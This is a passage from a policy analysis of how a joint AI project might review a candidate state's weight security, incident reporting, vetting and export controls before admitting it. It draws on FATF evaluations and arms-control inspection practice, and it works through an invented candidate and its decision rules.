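The calculation assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning an incident on the reviewers' list is no more likely to be in the log than any other incident. Secrecy breaks this assumption, because an incident that shuts down a public service is hard to keep out of either the log or the newspapers, while one that only three engineers know about may appear in neither. The invented figures below show how large the error can be.

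| | Conspicuous incidents | Quiet incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually happened | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| In the developer's log | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| On the reviewers' list | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| On both, on average | 8 | 0.2 | about 8 |

The reviewers would see the same 20, 12 and 8 as before and again estimate 30 incidents, when there were 60. Two thirds of the incidents went unlogged, twice the share the reviewers would estimate. The overlap is large because the shared incidents were conspicuous, so it doesn't show that the log is complete. Where secrecy is the main problem, reviewers should report such an estimate as a probable minimum.

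The log's sources can cause the same error. Under the EU code, developers look for incidents in police and media reports, social media and incident databases. If reviewers use the same newspapers, the lists will overlap because both sides read the same article. Reviewers can reduce this problem by setting aside log entries that the developer made only after the press reported the incident. The opposite error can occur if the log covers mostly internal faults and the outside list mostly harm to other companies. The two will then seldom overlap, and the estimate will be too high.

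The four known incidents missing from the log may be more informative than the total. If all four were minor and happened in one office, that office may need training. If all four involved the government's own use of the model, the members have a problem that a better log would not solve.

### Drills

Reviewers can avoid some of these difficulties by staging incidents themselves, since they know exactly what happened and when. An announced drill tests the reporting channel. At an agreed hour, the developer receives a description of a fictitious theft and must report it to the regulator and to the members' duty officers. The drill shows whether the telephone numbers work, whether anyone can send secret material at three in the morning, and who has to approve the message. If a minister must sign every report, reviewers should find out who signs when the minister cannot be reached.

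An unannounced drill also tests whether staff notice an incident and decide to report it. The reviewers' attack team could remove a dummy weights file, or testers could tell an AI agent to open a decoy document it isn't permitted to open. One official at the developer and one in the government would know about the drill, so they could stop it if someone was about to call the police or shut down a public service.

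If reviewers stage 12 such incidents over several months and the developer logs six, the 95% interval for its logging rate runs from about 21% to 79%. If the log also contains 20 real incidents, the central estimate of how many actually occurred is 40, with a range from about 25 to 95. The range is wide, but nobody in the candidate's government chose which incidents reviewers would know about. The estimate assumes that real incidents are as easy to notice as the staged ones.

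Drills test the ability to report incidents, but they are weaker evidence of willingness, because reporting a staged theft isn't embarrassing. Even if an engineer reports the dummy file within ten minutes, her managers might spend weeks discussing a real theft. Staff may also be more alert during a review, so reviewers could run a few drills after the visiting team has left, if the candidate has agreed.

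### Interviews and whistleblowers

Staff may know about incidents that never reached the log. Reviewers should choose interviewees themselves from the night and weekend on-call rosters, because managers would tend to send their most loyal colleagues if asked to choose. Specific questions, such as "What was the last thing that went wrong on your shift, and who did you tell?", work better than general ones because they give reviewers something to look up. The answers also give reviewers another list to compare with the log. If 20 people describe 15 separate incidents and the log contains six of them, reviewers will have a better idea of where reports get stuck.

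Many people will speak up only if they are safe from punishment. The EU code's signs of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, internal channels that people use, and no retaliation against anyone who takes a reasonable concern to the authorities. Reviewers can read the survey results, follow a few internal complaints to their outcome, and check whether the people who complained kept their jobs and received normal pay rises over the next two years. These findings would be documented evidence. The chairs who led drafting of the code's safety chapter thought current legal protection for whistleblowers was too limited, and recommended a dedicated channel to the AI Office for whistleblowers on AI.

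SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but it defines a "covered employee" narrowly, as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1107*). If 60 of the fictional candidate's 1,500 people had such a job, similar wording would leave out the other 1,440, including a technician who sees an unknown device plugged into a server. Other laws may fill part of the gap. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a company breaks Californian law if it fails to meet its reporting duties, and that whistleblower protections therefore apply.

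In a joint project, an engineer who tells the other members about a hidden theft is giving secret information to foreign states, which may be a crime at home. Reviewers should ask the candidate's lawyers to say in writing whether it would be. If the engineer could go to prison, the members cannot count on whistleblowers, however good the candidate's employment law is. One solution would be a confidential channel that accepts only a few agreed kinds of report, such as the theft of joint weights. Baker and colleagues similarly have in mind whistleblowing that is narrow in scope and not public. The candidate would have to exempt reports made through the channel from its secrecy laws before it joined.

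### Why an honest candidate can look worse

For example, one candidate might have logged 20 incidents, including 8 of the 12 that reviewers know about from other sources, while a second has logged two, including only one of the six known to reviewers. A minister who sees just the totals will prefer the second. The overlap method suggests that the first had about 30 incidents and the second about 12, so the second may have had fewer, although an estimate based on a single match is little better than a guess. But members would have heard about only one in six of the second candidate's incidents that reviewers could check, compared with two in three of the first's.

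If members penalise every reported incident, candidates will soon learn to report fewer. Suppose a candidate loses one point in the review for each incident it reports, and reviewers find a quarter of the incidents it hides. Reporting is then better for the candidate, on average, only if the penalty for a hidden incident that reviewers find is more than four points. If honest reports carry no penalty, any penalty for concealment makes reporting the better choice. The EU code partly follows this reasoning by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

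Members still cannot ignore the incidents themselves, because three thefts by the same route are evidence of bad security, whoever reported them. Reviewers can assess reporting and security separately. For reporting, they would use the share of independently known incidents that appear in the log, the time from discovery to notice, and the quality of the explanations. For security, they would assess the weakness each incident revealed and whether the developer has fixed it, so a well-explained and repaired fault would do the candidate little harm.

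The members could also offer an amnesty before the review begins. The candidate would have 60 days to add old incidents to its log without losing marks for having hidden them. Any unlogged incident that reviewers found later would count as concealment. A candidate might still hide a serious theft, because disclosing it could end its application regardless of the scoring rules.

Candidates may also try to manipulate the scores. One could fill its log with hundreds of trivial events to look open, so reviewers should calculate the shares for serious incidents alone. Another could leak incidents it has already logged, so that they appear on the reviewers' list and increase the overlap. Reviewers should find out how each outside source learned of an incident, and leave out any that the source learned of from the candidate itself.

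## Keeping politics out of the findings and the decision

Members of a joint project may have reasons to influence a review. A member that needs the candidate's chips may want lenient grades, and a member whose developer competes with the candidate's may want harsh ones. They can apply pressure while the reviewers write the technical finding, and again when the members vote on admission. A friendly reviewer might attribute the fictional candidate's 5,000 unexplained chips to slow paperwork, while a hostile one might call them a hidden cluster. At the vote, a member might accept the entire finding and still refuse the candidate over a trade dispute.

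### Can only the finding be impartial?

There is a good case that politics can be kept out of the findings but not out of the vote on admission. If reviewers time a data transfer, a second team with no stake in the result can time it again. A vote can't be checked this way, because it depends on whether governments trust the applicant, what its chips are worth to them and how a third country will react. Governments are also unlikely to agree to a treaty that obliges them to give secrets to an enemy. On this view, members should protect the findings from political influence and accept that the vote is political.

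One objection is that findings also depend on judgement. Somebody decides which routes the attack team tries, how many weeks it gets, and whether a 4% gap in the chip records is serious. RAND's experts could not agree on what would stop a leading state's intelligence agency, so reviewers who call a developer safe from one are giving an opinion. Members could also limit political discretion at the vote by agreeing in advance to admit any candidate that meets every requirement unless two thirds of them object.

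Both objections have some force, so the difference is one of degree. Reviewers can make most of a finding repeatable, which exposes bias even if it does not prevent it. Members can at least commit to voting rules and explain when they break them. Reviewers and members can also divide the work by subject, with reviewers estimating how likely a thief would be to get the shared secrets and members deciding how much such a loss would matter to them.

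### How the FATF rates a country

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), founded in 1989, sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has long had to produce technical findings about states in a political setting. It has 39 members, 37 of them states or territories, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre. Major banks adjust to its findings, as the American campaign group FACT Coalition points out, so a bad rating can be expensive.

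Evaluators rate a country in two ways, each on a four-level scale. For "technical compliance" they check its laws and institutions against 40 recommendations, and for "effectiveness" they judge how well the system works on 11 outcomes. The system that FATF (2022) adopted for the current round puts evaluations on a six-year cycle and gives countries three years to correct the faults.

The evaluators are usually five or six experts in law, finance and law enforcement, drawn mainly from member states. FATF's procedures require them to pass a training course and disclose conflicts of interest. They typically spend 13 to 16 working days in the country, and can ask to meet banks without an official in the room. Other members report how well the country has cooperated with them, and the country sees these reports and can respond to them.

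It takes at least another 29 weeks to turn the visit into a final report. The team sends the country a first draft with provisional ratings, and the country has four weeks to comment. Normally three reviewers, from countries other than the evaluators', then read a second draft. They can criticise it but not change it. After a meeting between the team and the country, all delegations see the text, and a working group selects up to seven issues for the plenary, the meeting of all members. The plenary can order changes only by consensus, and the finished report belongs to FATF as a whole. (FATF amended its procedures in June 2026, so some of these details, which date from October 2024, may have changed.)

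The consensus rule protects the evaluators from a majority that wants to punish a country, but it also lets one friendly delegation block a deserved downgrade. A country that wants better ratings therefore has the most to gain before the plenary, while it is still discussing the draft with the team.

FATF also has an admission procedure. Under its membership rules, an applicant gives a written commitment at ministerial level and agrees to be evaluated against the membership criteria. This is close to a pre-admission review, but it mostly covers laws, banks and police work, which an applicant can show to foreigners with less risk than the defences around a weights file.

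### What studies find about political influence

The most detailed statistical criticism comes from Littrell (2021), in *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments*, a personal paper by an official of the Central Bank of The Bahamas. He ranked 106 countries and territories by their FATF ratings and found that some ranked very differently in the two halves of the evaluation. The United States came 77th for technical compliance and 4th for effectiveness, while Vanuatu came 9th and 102nd.

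Littrell then compared 61 countries with white or black majorities. The regression controlled for national income, income per head, small-island status and whether the country was one of four rich former colonies (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Black-majority countries ranked about 8 places lower than white-majority ones for technical compliance, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For effectiveness, they ranked 22 places lower even when technical compliance was equal, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Small islands ranked another 20 places lower.

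These results suggest that evaluators were biased, but do not prove it. A small state may have copied good laws but lack the investigators to use them, and would then deserve a low effectiveness rating. Littrell could not compare the ratings with the true amount of money laundering, because nobody knows it. He concedes that fitting up to six variables to 61 countries exposes him to the charge of torturing the data. He also worked for the central bank of a small island state that FATF's system rates. Still, the gap appears in the half of the evaluation that relies more on judgement, where one would expect bias.

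Reviewers cannot avoid political bias by checking only laws and documents. Panama left FATF's "grey list" of countries with serious deficiencies in February 2016 and returned in June 2019, after evaluators had examined whether its system worked, according to RUSI's *Financial Crime Country Lists in a Fragmenting World Order*. Effectiveness ratings are more open to bias, but they are also more informative to other states. The best remedy for a joint project is probably to base judgements of effectiveness on recorded tests. If a country's customs officers stopped seven of ten test consignments, a reviewer who dislikes that country cannot easily write that they stopped two.

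Other studies cover what FATF does after the ratings. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2024) describes how the first blacklist had largely separate procedures, and how members suspended the process mainly because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund strongly criticised it. From 2007 members used evaluation reports to draw up the lists. Grey-listing now depends mainly on fixed thresholds, such as 15 or more poor ratings for technical compliance, according to the Basel Institute on Governance (2025), a Swiss anti-corruption organisation.

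Fixed thresholds have not removed politics from FATF's lists. In *The geopolitics of Pakistan’s 2018 greylisting by the Financial Action Task Force*, Shah (2021) argues that FATF had valid grounds for listing Pakistan, but that pressure from the United States and India led it to disregard its own procedures to act quickly. The rules also leave room for discretion, since any delegation can nominate a country for review before its next evaluation.

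Membership can also depend on wider politics. FATF's *Fourth round ratings* dates Russia's suspension to 24 February 2023, a year to the day after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A joint project's members would no doubt want to be free to do the same. If they suspend a state because of a war, they should say so openly and leave its security grades unchanged.

### Criteria before candidates, and founders first

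Members can keep some of the politics out by fixing the criteria before anyone applies. If they decide how many unexplained chips are acceptable after they learn that the fictional candidate has 5,000, its friends will propose a limit of 6,000 and its rivals one of 4,000. FATF similarly judges each country by the standards in force on the date its written submission is due.

This safeguard fails if members can guess who will apply and write the criteria with that state in mind. It also fails if the criteria are vague, since anyone can interpret a phrase such as "fully effective" however they like. Criteria can also go out of date. AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an analysis published by Uppsala University. Members could revise the criteria every January and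 apply the new version only to candidates that apply afterwards, unless it closes a weakness attackers are already using.

The founding members should take the same test as candidates. Otherwise a candidate can fairly complain that it has to meet a standard its judges may not meet, and members would not know whether their own copies of the weights are safe. FATF lists equal treatment among the principles of its evaluations, and in 2026 it has been evaluating the United States, a founding member. Campaigners as well as governments take an interest in these evaluations. Just Security calls the US evaluation a chance to hold Washington to account for using financial-crime rules against non-profit organisations.

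But founders can postpone their own reviews or grade one another gently. According to Littrell's figures, 78 non-members of FATF had been evaluated by April 2021 in the round that began in 2014, but nine of its 37 member countries had not. A joint project could require its founders to be reviewed before it opens applications. It should also decide beforehand what happens to a founder that fails. Members are unlikely to expel a state that supplies half the chips, but they could stop sending it new weights until it fixes the problem.

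### Who should do the reviewing?

If each member nominates a reviewer, the candidate's sponsor and the candidate's main rival may both have someone on the team. A standing team that works for the joint project would have less reason to favour either, and it could apply the same standard to every candidate.

Evidence from arms control gives some support to this idea. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They distinguished "party-on-party" inspection, in which states inspect one another, from inspection by an institution, whether the treaty created it or it already existed. Institutions supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of multilateral cases but only 4.9% of bilateral ones. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same database but counts 31 agreements, reports that 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms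 were party-on-party. That leaves 38 multilateral mechanisms, of which 18 used an institution and 20 did not, so inspection by the parties was slightly more common even in multilateral cases.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues infer that a neutral secretariat solves a coordination problem and produces findings that are "harder to dismiss as politically motivated". Ten states that inspect one another form 45 pairs, and forty form 780, so a shared inspectorate saves a great deal of work. That advantage is smaller in a pre-admission review, where all the members examine one candidate.

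We cannot test the claim about dismissal with these counts, though it may well be true. The counts record which inspectors states agreed to, and a state can agree to an inspector and later reject the findings. Chennery and colleagues add that institutions carried out 9 of 13 "challenge" verifications, which follow an accusation, though institutions account for only 21% of all mechanisms. This suggests that states prefer an institution when they distrust each other, but 13 is a small sample, and challenge inspections are concentrated in multilateral treaties, where institutions are more common.

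A proper test would compare how often accused states and their allies rejected the findings of each kind of inspector in similar disputes. FATF's history gives some reason for doubt, since it is an established institution with published procedures and is still accused of bias. Andersson Sundén and colleagues themselves note that states tend not to request challenge inspections against a violator with a powerful patron. A neutral team may make a finding more credible, but governments could still decline to act on it.

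The practical obstacle is pay. Inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI developers may earn between $500,000 and $3 million, according to the Uppsala figures. A standing team of 12 would cost at most about $1.6 million a year on inspectors' salaries, but at least $6 million on engineers' salaries. A joint project could afford $6 million, which is little more than 1% of the cost of a leading training run in 2025, if its members did not insist on civil-service salaries. At $3 million each, the team would cost $36 million a year, which would be harder to justify.

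Some engineers would rather build models than inspect them, whatever the pay, and a reviewer who hopes for a job at the candidate's developer may grade that developer leniently. The chemical weapons inspectorate limits its staff to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. Longer contracts would keep experienced people but could bring them too close to the developers they visit regularly. FATF avoids salaries by requiring its members to supply experts or pay a charge. A joint project could borrow engineers on the same terms, though their careers would still depend on the governments that sent them.

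Reviewers need vetting and recusal rules that require anyone with a conflict of interest to step aside. They should disclose past employers, shares, family ties and any work for an intelligence service. Members might bar anyone who worked for the candidate's developer or a direct competitor in the past three years, and keep nationals of the sponsor and the main rival off the grading panel. In a field this small, strict rules could exclude most of the people who understand the systems, so members may have to let a conflicted specialist explain a technical point while somebody else assigns the grade. Recusal also depends on reviewers disclosing their conflicts, which a reviewer who secretly reports to his government will not do.

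### Two blind teams and a right of reply

A second team can grade the same evidence without knowing the first team's grades. The visiting team would record what it saw and prepare a file for each claim. A desk team elsewhere would read the files, with the candidate's name removed, and assign its own grades. The two teams would compare results only afterward.

The direction of their disagreements may reveal more than the number. Suppose they grade 40 claims, agree on 34, and differ on six. If the visiting team gave the higher grade in all six, it may have grown too friendly with its hosts. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, all six would go the same way only about one time in 32 (2 × 0.5⁶). Three differences in each direction would look more like ordinary uncertainty.

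Blind grading cannot correct a biased choice of evidence. If the visiting team never asked about the night shift, neither team will find anything wrong with it. Both teams may also share a mistaken belief, for example that a certain chip is secure. And hiding the state's name may not work, because an expert who reads about a 2-terabyte model and 100,000 chips can probably guess the state.

The candidate should then have a chance to correct factual errors, since reviewers may have counted a superchip as one processor or overlooked a log on another server. A month for written corrections, each with supporting evidence, would resemble FATF's first round of comments. But the reply could turn into bargaining, in which a government with many lawyers contests every sentence until tired reviewers raise a grade to end the argument. Members can make this harder by accepting new evidence but not appeals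 for a different grade on the same evidence, and by listing in the final report every grade that changed after the draft, with the reason. Littrell complains that countries outside FATF typically learn of changes made by its secretariat and plenary only after the decision.

### Published grades and written reasons

If the members publish the grades, outsiders can see whether the vote followed them. The members might publish a table that grades export enforcement as "observed, below the required standard" and keep the addresses and attack routes in the restricted report. But attackers can learn from a low grade where to look, so the members may have to delay publication until the candidate has repaired the fault.

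Other people will also use published grades for purposes they do not suit. The US State Department publishes an annual list of "major money laundering countries" and says it is not a blacklist, but Littrell found that compilers of risk indexes use it as a rating anyway. In 2021 the list included 34 of the 37 independent states in the western hemisphere and, by his estimate, only about 36% of those elsewhere, so inclusion is weak evidence of how risky a particular country in the Americas is. A joint project's grades might similarly be used in chip licensing decisions or investors' credit models. Each grade should therefore be published with the test's date and scope and the result's expiry date.

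Members that vote against the finding should give written reasons. A member that rejects a candidate that meets the standard would state whether it disputes the evidence or objects on other grounds. The same rule should apply to a member that supports a candidate that failed, since admitting an ally that failed can do more harm than rejecting a rival that passed. Governments can get around the rule by writing "national security" every time. Sometimes the real reason will come from an informant they have to protect, and they could then give a fuller explanation to a small group of cleared members. Over ten votes, the other members could at least tell from a pattern of empty explanations who ignores the findings.

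### How grades become a decision

Averaging the results could admit a candidate with a serious weakness in one area. Suppose members score each of five areas out of ten and set the pass mark at an average of 6. A candidate with 9 for weight security, 8 for vetting, 7 each for chips and incident reporting, and 3 for export enforcement would pass with 6.8. Smugglers could still send the project's chips through its ports, because secure server rooms don't prevent smuggling.

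Each area therefore needs its own minimum. FATF uses such minimums to decide how closely to watch a country after an evaluation. One "non-compliant" rating among the 40 recommendations is enough to put a country under closer follow-up, even if the other 39 are perfect. One "low" rating among the 11 outcomes has the same effect, as does a "partially compliant" rating on any of six particularly important recommendations. Lesser faults count only when there are several.

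A joint project could copy this combination of a few absolute requirements and a limit on smaller faults. If any small fault could block admission, a hostile member could keep an applicant out by searching until it found one. Some controls make up for weaknesses elsewhere because they stop the same attack. For example, a two-person rule for the custodians of the weights limits what a spy can do if vetting misses him. Reviewers should credit that rule when they assess insider theft, where they can test it, but should not give a general bonus for it.

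Each requirement also needs a minimum evidence grade. A candidate could then fall short because its defence is poor or because it has offered weak evidence for a good defence. If only the evidence is weak, the candidate may need just another week of testing.

Members can admit or refuse the candidate outright, attach conditions to its admission, or admit it in stages, sharing at each stage only what its verified controls can protect.

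| What members share | What reviewers must have verified |
|---|---|
| Warnings about incidents and AI risks | The candidate can receive secret messages and has passed a reporting drill |
| API access to a finished model | It checks who uses the model and stops resale |
| One area of research | The walls between research teams hold in a test, and vetting covers everyone with access |
| AI chips | Its chip records balance within an agreed limit, and its customs service meets the agreed standard |
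| A copy of the weights | All of the above, and a red-team test against the agreed class of attacker |

These stages begin with access the project can cut off and end with files it can never recall. The order can vary, since a state might contribute chips before it receives any research. The weakness of staging is that members may keep a newcomer at the first stage for political reasons while it contributes money and staff. To prevent that, members could promise in advance that a candidate moves up once it passes the listed tests, unless they vote to stop it and explain why.

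Conditions can become a hidden refusal in the same way. A condition to "improve transparency", for example, could keep the fictional candidate waiting forever. A good condition would be "explain at least 4,000 of the 5,000 missing chips by 30 June". FATF tries to limit priority actions, normally to two or three for each outcome, and later rates each one as fully, largely, partly or not addressed.

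### When findings expire

A pass should expire, because networks, staff and governments change. FATF's six-year cycle would be far too slow for weight security. A joint project might repeat red-team tests every six months and the other checks every year, with a full review every two years. Members would also have to decide what happens if nobody votes before a pass expires. If access continues until all members agree to end it, a single member can protect a careless ally. Requiring unanimity to renew access would instead let a single member force out a careful rival. It would probably be least political to reduce the state to API access automatically until it has a new review.

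Some events should trigger a new review before the expiry date:

- theft of weights, or an incident that members learned of from somebody else;
- a new owner of the developer, or a new site for the weights;
- repeal of an important export, vetting or whistleblower law;
- one of the candidate's declared chips turning up in a barred country.

FATF has comparable rules. Its plenary can ask for a new report if a country's compliance has fallen significantly, for instance because a court has weakened investigators' powers or the legislature has repealed part of the law. However, somebody has to raise the matter first. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend automatic triggers so that inspections do not depend on one state's willingness to accuse another. A precise list of triggers also protects the newcomer, because a rival cannot demand a new review every month on a vague suspicion. But an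 incident trigger gives a state another reason to hide incidents, so an incident that is reported promptly should lead to a review of only the affected system, and one that is concealed should lead to a review of everything.

A new review cannot undo earlier sharing. If the fictional candidate fails a review in its third year, the members can withhold the next model, but they have to trust the candidate's promise to delete the one they already shared.

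### The result for the fictional candidate

Suppose the review has produced the results in the table, most of which appeared in the worked examples. The last two columns show one possible decision.

| Area | Main result | Evidence | What members decide | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Ten attempts to remove the dummy file failed | Tested, for attackers no better than the testers | No copy of the weights until an elite team has tried from inside the network | 6 months |
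| Data centres and chips | 5,000 of 118,000 delivered chips unexplained | Documented overall, observed where reviewers counted | No weights or extra chips until the gap is below 1,000 | 1 year |
| Export enforcement | 57 of 60 re-exported chips found | Observed for those 60 | No extra chips until reviewers have made another 540 checks | 1 year |
| Personnel vetting | Clear rules, but 140 active badges without a vetting record | Documented; the loyalty of staff is trusted | No shared research until the developer has vetted these people or cancelled their badges | 1 year |
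| Incident reporting | 8 of 12 known incidents in the log; the reporting channel worked in a drill | Documented for the log, tested for the channel | Exchange of warnings now, with a duty to report to all members | 6 months |

The members would admit this candidate to the exchange of warnings. They could add API access for a short list of government and university users once reviewers have checked that the list works. If the developer deals with the 140 badges and its research teams cannot read each other's files, the members could open one area of shared research within months. Sharing weights would take longer, because the missing chips could be used to run copies of the shared model in secret.

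### A wrong admission or a wrong refusal

Members can still make the wrong decision in either direction. Admitting an insecure state may let a thief copy the weights. If members refuse a secure state, they lose its researchers and 100,000 chips, and it may build or join a rival project.

A simple calculation shows how much certainty they need. Let *p* be the probability that the candidate's security is inadequate, *L* the cost of wrongly admitting it and *R* the cost of wrongly refusing it. The expected cost of admission is *pL*, and that of refusal is (1 − *p*)*R*. Admission is the better choice when

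*p* < *R* / (*R* + *L*)

If wrongly giving a state access to the weights would do nine times as much harm as wrongly refusing it, *p* has to be below 10%. For API access, which members can withdraw, a wrong admission might do only twice as much harm as a wrong refusal, and the limit rises to 33%. If the reviewers put *p* between 15% and 30%, the members should withhold the weights and grant API access. Staged admission can therefore be the best choice on the evidence, not just a diplomatic compromise.

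Reviewers can defend a range for *p* with tests and records, although uncertainty about past thefts and the candidate's future intentions will keep that range wide. The members should judge *L* and *R* themselves, and their judgments will differ. A member with a leading developer has more to lose from a theft, while a member short of chips has more to lose from a refusal. They can argue about these losses openly. But if a member insists that *p* is 60% when the reviewers found 15–30%, the others should ask that member for evidence.

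Officials also have a personal reason to prefer refusal. They would be publicly blamed for a theft after admission, whereas few people would ever learn that a state they had turned away was secure. Members can correct for this by requiring every refusal to list the failed requirements and give a date for reapplying. For the fictional candidate, the first items on that list would be the missing chips and the 140 badges.
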